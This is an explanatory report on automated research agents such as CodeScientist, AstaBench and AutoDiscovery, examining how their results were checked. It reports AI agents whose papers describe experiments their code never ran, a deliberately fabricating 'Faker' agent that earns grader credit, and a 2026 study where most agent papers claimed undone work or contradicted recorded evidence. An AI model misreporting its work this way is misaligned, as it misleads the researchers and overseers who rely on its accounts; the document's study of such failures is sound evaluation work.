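CodeScientist reported testing the graph-memory agent against a ReAct baseline on the easy version of DiscoveryWorld's Proteomics theme, in which the agent has to find the species with unusual protein levels. Each agent made 50 attempts of up to 50 steps. The graph-memory agent had a mean procedure score of 0.29, compared with 0.12 for the baseline, but neither completed any task. The author who reviewed the code noted that the result "appears true" and that the graphs were fairly simple.

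The code printed in the paper's appendix is evidence against that verdict. Neither agent calls a language model, so the baseline is not a ReAct agent in the usual sense. Both agents follow fixed rules to pick up the protein meter, measure any animal within reach, and otherwise move. The program adds to the graph and saves it at every step but never uses it to choose an action. The supposedly graph-based agent probably scores higher because, unlike the baseline, it remembers the direction in which it saw an unmeasured animal and tries to avoid places it has already visited.

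Neither agent could have completed the task, because the code has no step for planting the flag that marks the answer. The graph-memory agent could not have identified the odd species either. It looks for a protein level more than two standard deviations from the mean, and it stores one reading for each of three species names. Among $n$ readings, none can be further from the mean than

$$\frac{n-1}{\sqrt{n}}$$

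standard deviations, which for three readings is about 1.15.

The appendix shows only one program for this idea, and some of the other four runs may have built a real graph-based agent. Judged by the printed code, though, this experiment is unfaithful, because its report describes something that its code did not do. CodeScientist's report lists "full use of GPT-4o-mini for graph analysis" among the things not achieved, which hints at the problem. Jansen and colleagues also warn that they may have missed some inaccurate reports. The experiment on simple and complex states has a smaller mismatch of the same kind. Its report gives 25 games, but the printed code plays only 13 at each level of complexity.

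### Why seven approved results fell

The three outside reviewers were language-processing researchers who had published on agents and virtual environments. They saw the generated papers but not the code, so they could catch a weak design but couldn't tell whether the program did what the paper described. One of the ratings they could give, "likely sound", was explicitly for methods that looked sound "assuming faithful execution".

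They rejected six of the 19 results, three of which had compared an agent with nothing better than random actions. The author who examined the code and reran the experiments then rejected seven of the 13 they had passed. That makes 13 rejections in the paper's table, although its caption gives 11. The seven failed for these reasons:

- **Too few samples:** three agents had beaten their baselines, but the advantage vanished in larger reruns. One used a custom planner, one kept a map of locations and one kept a history of its recent actions.
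- **An unused graph:** one agent was supposed to build a graph, check it and act on it. It built the graph, then picked its actions at random, as did its baseline.
- **A weak test:** an experiment on managing social relationships used an overly simple benchmark of its own making, few samples and an unvalidated language-model judge.
- **A trivial agent:** one "learned" agent was partly hard-coded and otherwise reinvented a standard statistical model.
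- **A weak baseline:** an agent that predicted what it could do with each object beat only random actions, on ScienceWorld.

All three reviewers gave eight of the 19 results full marks for both soundness and novelty, but the author rejected four of those eight after checking the code. For these papers, unanimous approval was a poor guide to whether a result would pass that check.

Automated reviewers have the same difficulty. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) tested a language-model classifier on flaws in AI research systems' work. When the classifier had only a system's paper, it detected data leakage (the use of test data in training) with 45.5% accuracy, slightly below chance. Its accuracy rose to 80% when it also had the logs and code.

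Errors are not easy to find even with the code. Jansen and colleagues found that a program often does much of what its report describes, and that the error can be in one or a few lines. Published code also does not show whether a particular run produced the reported number. The 2026 survey *Autonomous Research Agents* found that 83% of such systems release code, but only 38% release the random seeds and execution records needed to check this.

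### One interesting run out of five

CodeScientist flagged an idea if any one of its five runs looked interesting, which gives chance five opportunities. Suppose an idea is worthless and each run has a 5% probability of a false positive. If the runs are independent, the probability that at least one looks interesting is

$$1 - 0.95^5 \approx 0.23.$$

Fifty worthless ideas would then produce about 11 flags. Only 41% of runs finished, which lowers the share of ideas flagged to roughly 10%, or five flags. But a false-positive rate of 5% per run is probably too low, because the instructions also let Claude flag a difference that was merely "trending towards significance" in a small experiment.

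The meta-analysis could have removed most of these flukes by requiring runs to agree. The probability of the same false positive in four of five independent runs is about 3 in 100,000. But the system did not require agreement before flagging an idea. Because so many runs failed, a strict rule would also have discarded good ideas that had only one or two finished experiments.

Instead, the larger reruns did most of this work and exposed the three vanishing effects. Comments in the printed programs suggest how; one records an increase from 10 to 50 attempts. Running the same program for longer is a good check against luck, but it repeats any mistake in the program, so someone still has to read the code. Someone also has to question the design, because the five runs share a plan, and if that plan calls for a random baseline, a mediocre agent may beat it all five times.

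### Less human help and newer models

Jansen and colleagues also ran a pilot with no human selection or comments, in which 100 ideas produced two candidate discoveries that passed only the internal review. They also reran the 50 selected ideas without the expert's comments and found four of the original six discoveries.

They warn that both samples are too small for firm conclusions. Results vary widely between runs even with identical plans, and larger tests were too expensive. The drop from six to four is especially hard to interpret because the paper reports no rerun *with* the comments, which might also have lost two discoveries. The gap between 2% and 12% is larger and fits the pilot's other problems, such as duplicate ideas and more failed programs. It mainly suggests that an expert can pick better ideas than the system does by default, though the two rates also come from different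 standards of review.

The final count of six also depends on the judgment of one inside reviewer, who was one of the system's authors and had an obvious interest in its success. This reviewer was strict enough to reject more than half of what the outside reviewers had passed, but the graph-memory result shows why a second reader would have helped. No independent team appears to have published a replication of the six.

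A newer model than Claude 3.5 Sonnet would almost certainly finish more runs. For example, 9% of runs failed because the program exceeded the model's output limit of about 8,000 tokens (word fragments). But a model that programs better might not use better controls. *TruthInsightBench* (2026) scored four more recent coding agents on open-ended research. They earned 78–81% of the available credit for leaving evidence that others could check, but only 11–16% for testing their findings against controls. The second score is low partly because of the test itself, since an agent working in one continuous session cannot prove that it set its criteria in advance. But the agents also rarely held back data to test a finding, even when they had enough.

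## Checking and steering automated research: AstaBench, AutoDiscovery and Clark's public statements

CodeScientist relied on an expert to choose which ideas to run and on one of its authors to read the code and find out which results were true. Two later Ai2 projects automate parts of this work. AstaBench uses a language model to grade finished research projects, and AutoDiscovery chooses its own hypotheses.

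### AstaBench: most of the steps, almost none of the projects

*AstaBench* (Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues, 2025) introduced a collection of more than 2,400 problems for research agents, covering literature search, coding, data analysis and whole research projects. It comes from Asta, the project Clark co-leads. According to the paper, Clark, Jansen, Bhavana Dalvi and Rosni Vasu did the research on the whole-project tasks.

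There are 40 standard and 40 hard test tasks of this kind, all about AI or language processing. In one, the agent investigates whether prompts that work well for large language models also help smaller models classify text. For each task, the agent gets the question and detailed steps, and must submit a report, its code and any data it produced. Because the agent is given the steps, the tasks barely test whether it can plan a study.

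CodeScientist's idea generator wrote the standard tasks from pairs of widely cited papers, and another program, HypER, wrote the hard ones from research trends. People then fixed or discarded the infeasible tasks. Each task has its own machine-written rubric, which lists the required steps. A language model checks the report, code and data for each step and combines the three verdicts. By contrast, CodeScientist's outside reviewers saw only the papers it produced.

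| Agent | Language model | Steps completed: standard, hard | Whole projects completed: standard, hard | Cost per standard task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.5%, 68.2% | 0%, 3% | $10.64 |
| CodeScientist | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 65.3%, 64.5% | 5%, 3% | $2.76 |
| Faker | GPT-4.1 | 39.2%, 25.4% | 0%, 0% | $0.03 |

Panda, another Ai2 agent, writes a plan and then carries it out by writing and running code. Each set has 40 tasks, so 5% is two tasks and 3% is one.

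The two measures diverge because a project usually has 10 to 15 required steps and a single failure spoils it. If an agent completes each step with probability $p$, and the steps are independent, it completes all $n$ of them with probability $p^n$. At 90% per step, that gives

$$0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$$

for ten steps and about 0.21 for fifteen. At 70% per step, ten steps give about 3%, which is close to what Panda and CodeScientist achieved. An agent would need about 93% per step to finish even half of its ten-step projects.

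Real steps are not independent, since a bad dataset can ruin every step that follows. When failures cluster this way, more projects would normally be perfect than the formula predicts. But the judge's mistakes also compound across steps. A judge that wrongly failed 3% of correct steps would reject about a quarter of perfect ten-step projects, so grading errors may explain some of the near-zero scores.

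Faker tests the grading by asking a language model to make up the report, code and data without doing any research. It still got credit for 39% of the steps in the standard projects. A ReAct agent using GPT-5, which could run real experiments, got 30%, although the margins of error overlap. Panda's 70% looks less impressive given that a system can score about 39% without doing any research. Faker completed no whole projects, so fabrication is less likely to earn credit on that stricter measure. But Panda also completed none of the standard projects, so a zero on that measure does not distinguish honest, incomplete work from fabrication.

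All these scores are for 2025 models, and newer models have improved quickly on related work. Terminal-Bench-Science, a Stanford-led test, has 70 tasks taken from scientists' own research. When the test was first released, the best model, Claude Opus 5, solved 30.0% of them. GPT-6 Astra has since reached 68.1%, according to the leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench-Science* page. Current models would probably also complete many more of AstaBench's steps. Because success rates compound across steps, even a modest gain per step could greatly increase the number of finished projects.

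### How AutoDiscovery chooses a hypothesis

While AstaBench specifies what the agent should study, *AutoDiscovery* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025, with Clark as last author) describes a system that is given a dataset but no question. The system proposes a hypothesis, tests it by writing Python code to analyse the data rather than by running laboratory experiments, and uses what it has found to propose another.

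The system needs a way to tell promising hypotheses from dull ones. Agarwal and colleagues argue that "interesting" is too vague to automate because human reviewers often disagree about it, so they use Bayesian surprise instead. This measures how far evidence moves the belief of an observer, in this case the language model itself, GPT-4o.

Let $\theta$ be the probability that the data support a hypothesis $H$. The system asks GPT-4o $n$ times whether $H$ is true, first without the test results and then with them. If it answers yes $k_0$ times before and $k_1$ times after, the two beliefs are

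$$P(\theta) = \text{Beta}(1+k_0,\; 1+n-k_0)$$

$$P(\theta \mid \text{results}) = \text{Beta}(1+k_0+k_1,\; 1+2n-k_0-k_1).$$

A Beta distribution spreads belief over the values from 0 to 1, and the mean of $\text{Beta}(a,b)$ is $a/(a+b)$. Bayesian surprise is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the later belief from the earlier one:

$$\text{BS}(H) = \int_0^1 P(\theta \mid \text{results}) \,\ln \frac{P(\theta \mid \text{results})}{P(\theta)}\, d\theta.$$

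The divergence is zero if the belief has not changed. In an invented example, GPT-4o answers yes eight times out of ten before the test and once out of ten afterwards. Its mean belief falls from 0.75 to 0.45, and the divergence is about 2.4.

The system counts a result as a surprise only if the mean belief crosses one half. Because the later belief pools both rounds of answers, a fall from eight yeses to three does not count. The pooled mean is still 0.55, even though the model now mostly answers no. But a change from five yeses to six does count, because the belief started at exactly one half. The search reward depends only on whether a surprise occurred, not on the size of the divergence, so a result that left GPT-4o's belief near one half can get the same reward as one that reversed a firm belief.

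To decide where to look next, AutoDiscovery uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from programs that play Go. Each node of the tree is a tested hypothesis, and the nodes below it are follow-ups. Starting from the top, the system moves to the node with the highest value of

$$\frac{\text{surprises at or below the node}}{N} + C\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N_{\text{parent}}}{N}},$$

where $N$ is the number of visits to the node and $N_{\text{parent}}$ the number of visits to the one above it. The first term favours lines of inquiry that have already produced surprises. The second favours neglected ones, and the constant $C$ sets the balance. A further rule lets a node have more follow-ups only as its visits increase, which stops the system from pouring its whole budget into one branch. GPT-4o writes each new hypothesis after reading the results along the branch, the system tests it, and the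 outcome updates every node above.

Agarwal and colleagues let each method test 500 hypotheses on each of 21 datasets, from fields including biology, economics and finance. Tree search found 5–29% more surprises than the alternatives, such as always following the best result so far, and did best on 17 of the datasets.

These are surprises to GPT-4o, which may simply be ignorant of something that every specialist knows. The researchers therefore showed more than 500 hypotheses to people with a master's degree or doctorate in science or engineering, three for each hypothesis. They found 67% of AutoDiscovery's hypotheses surprising. When the same search instead rewarded hypotheses that GPT-4o called surprising, interesting or useful, the shares were 11%, 15% and 21%. (The 67% is higher than the rate in any of the three groups into which the paper divides raters by familiarity with the subject,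 so the overall figure must use a different calculation.)

However, the raters did not find the surprising hypotheses any more interesting. They gave AutoDiscovery 0.73 for interest and 0.79 for usefulness, and all three alternatives scored within 0.03 of those figures. Agarwal and colleagues take this as a sign that interest and usefulness are too subjective to measure well. It could equally mean that surprise is a poor guide to what is worth knowing.

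Surprise is also a flawed target because a coding mistake, a data error or a fluke can overturn a belief as easily as a real finding, and the formula has no term to distinguish them. The coding seems to have been good, though. Two people checked 175 experiments on one dataset and judged that about 98% of the programs followed the plan faithfully. That is far better than CodeScientist's record, probably because a short analysis of an existing table leaves less room for error than building and testing an agent.

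### What cancer researchers made of the surprises

Ai2 released AutoDiscovery on 12 February 2026 as an experimental feature of Asta, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ai2 introduces AutoDiscovery, an automated scientific discovery AI system* (2026). Researchers at the Providence Swedish Cancer Institute in Seattle were among those who worked with it. Ai2's *The hard parts of AI-assisted science* (2026), published that September, reports that some of the system's statistically surprising results were hard to interpret biologically or medically until experts supplied the background. It also reports that the system became much more useful once the researchers contributed their own knowledge.

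The account gives no examples or count of the senseless hypotheses, so it doesn't show how common they were. But Ai2 had little reason to invent a fault in its own product, and a search that rewards surprise would be expected to have this one. A finding may score as surprising because it is new, or because the model lacks information about how the hospital selected its patients.

The same article reports on an August 2026 event at Ai2 and does not list Clark among the speakers. Bodhisattwa Prasad Majumder, who helped build AutoDiscovery, said there that current agents are hard to steer through a long investigation, during which a scientist may want to add a dataset or redirect the work without starting again. Hoifung Poon of the company Recursion distinguished tedious work that people know how to do, which is fairly easy to verify, from new ideas, which may need replication before anyone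 can judge them.

Abraham Flaxman, an editor of the *Journal of Privacy and Confidentiality*, described a contrasting case at the event, in which a researcher had an AI system test the algorithms in his own published papers. The system flagged an error. The researcher investigated, decided the system was right and asked the journal to retract the paper.

### What Clark himself has said

Few of Clark's own statements on automated science are readily available. The main source is an October 2023 workshop, and the relevant chapter of its proceedings, the National Academies' *Next Steps for AI for Scientific Discovery* (2024), paraphrases him instead of quoting him.

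Clark discussed how to set a challenge that would get other researchers working on discovery systems, and he drew on Ai2's experience with school science exams. In 2015 Ai2 offered a $50,000 prize for a program that could pass the multiple-choice part of an eighth-grade test. The contest attracted 170 teams, and none scored above 60%. By 2023 the test was largely solved, and Clark named explanation and scientific discovery as the new challenges.

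Clark proposed two challenges. In the first, organizers would plant synthetic papers in a large collection of scientific literature, and a system would have to find the "discoveries" hidden in them, such as a paper that contradicts the majority view. The second, which became DiscoveryWorld, was a simulated environment where an agent might have to find out why the researchers there were mysteriously falling ill. He said a good challenge should have clear, automated metrics and several levels of passing, and should give entrants plenty of time to prepare. In the discussion he added that it is hard to find one challenge that would engage scientists from many fields, and suggested literature management and general hypothesis formation as candidates.

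These remarks are about measuring progress. The chapter includes no comments from him on how much autonomy such systems should have, who should answer for their mistakes, or misuse. The Biotech Podcast episode *Dr Peter Clark* (2020) and a GeekWire report of a 2016 talk are about Aristo and tests of intelligence. On his web page, Clark describes Aristo's aim as building agents that can "systematically reason, explain, and continually improve over time", particularly for scientific discovery.

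His co-authored papers go further, but those are joint statements. The DiscoveryWorld paper says that automated discovery could speed up progress in areas such as medicine and chemistry, and that people with harmful intentions could use it to speed up harmful discoveries. In AutoDiscovery, Agarwal and colleagues say they remain cautious about open-ended discovery systems without guardrails, academic scepticism and peer review.

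### How much autonomy?

Lange, Grillotti and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Agentic Scientist* for giving agents more of the work. They are at Sakana AI, which has built automated research systems since 2024. In their latest system, one agent writes a falsifiable hypothesis, a plan and the checks that the result must pass, and a second agent then runs the experiment. Other agents add baselines and test the method with one component changed at a time. The system keeps the final evaluation data separate from the data used in the search, and an auditing agent compares the numbers in the draft paper with the stored results.

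These are sensible answers to the faults that invalidated many of CodeScientist's results. Running without people, the system also produced an optimization method that matched or beat a standard one, CMA-ES, on five of seven control tasks it had not trained on. Anyone can test such a method by running it, without relying on the paper that describes it.

But Lange and colleagues also write that fully autonomous agents have a limited "ideation radius" and tend to make small improvements to whatever already scores well. The ALIFE 2026 conference accepted a paper from a version that worked with human researchers, who edited and verified the text, so the acceptance is evidence for collaboration more than for autonomy.

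*Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026) provides the strongest recent evidence for keeping people involved. Scientists at US national laboratories each contributed an unpublished direction for following up their own work, with a list of conditions that a good paper would have to meet. Nine leading agents wrote 15 papers each, in fields such as plasma physics and quantum computing. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions. That result might simply reflect the compounding seen in AstaBench, since a paper fails if it misses one condition. More worrying, 114 of the papers (84%) failed an integrity check, most often because they described work that nobody had done or gave numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence. Unfaithful reporting has therefore continued since the models of 2025.

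Choosing the next experiment is also still difficult for agents. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) took 20 decisions from real laboratory records in drug discovery and genomics, gave agents only what the laboratory knew at the time, and asked what to do next. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the grading criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%. The criteria follow what the laboratory actually decided, so an agent with a different but equally good idea would lose marks. The agents interpreted past experiments well, and they did much better when given a one-sentence hint, which showed that they had the knowledge they needed. This is a reason to keep experts involved in choosing experiments.

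Automated research also raises the question of who is accountable for a false result. At the 2023 workshop, Deborah Johnson of the University of Virginia warned that calling an AI system autonomous lets scientists deflect accountability, according to the National Academies' *Hurdles for AI for Scientific Discovery* (2024).

Human judgment is also fallible. CodeScientist's internal reviewer passed the graph-memory result, and Flaxman's author had published an error that a machine later found. Still, the 2026 evidence supports giving agents more freedom to carry out experiments than to choose them or report on them. Extra autonomy is easiest to justify where checking is easy and does not depend on the system's own account of what it did.

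### Why a proof is easier to check

Mathematics has such a check. The newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026) that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used the company's AI, Claude, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He released the proof that month as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026) reports that the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct the day after its release, after several independent checks.

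People can accept a proof in Lean without reading every line if they trust a much smaller checking program and confirm that it checked the theorem they care about, with no extra assumptions. This is true however an AI system found the proof, and whether or not it described its work honestly. CodeScientist's programs were far shorter, but a person had to read them.

Other checks can partly substitute for experiments. Edison Scientific has agents redo the analyses in published biology papers, and a program compares 138 of their outputs, such as tables of active genes, with the originals. The best average score in October 2026 was 0.523, by Gemini 4 Argon. This comparison needs no judge, but it works only when the answer is already known. For a new result, software can rerun the code and compare the numbers, but it cannot as easily determine whether the baseline was fair, whether the findings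 hold beyond the sample, or whether the report accurately describes the code. For example, a rerun of CodeScientist's graph-memory program would probably produce similar scores, but those scores would not show that the baseline was not the ReAct agent described in the report.
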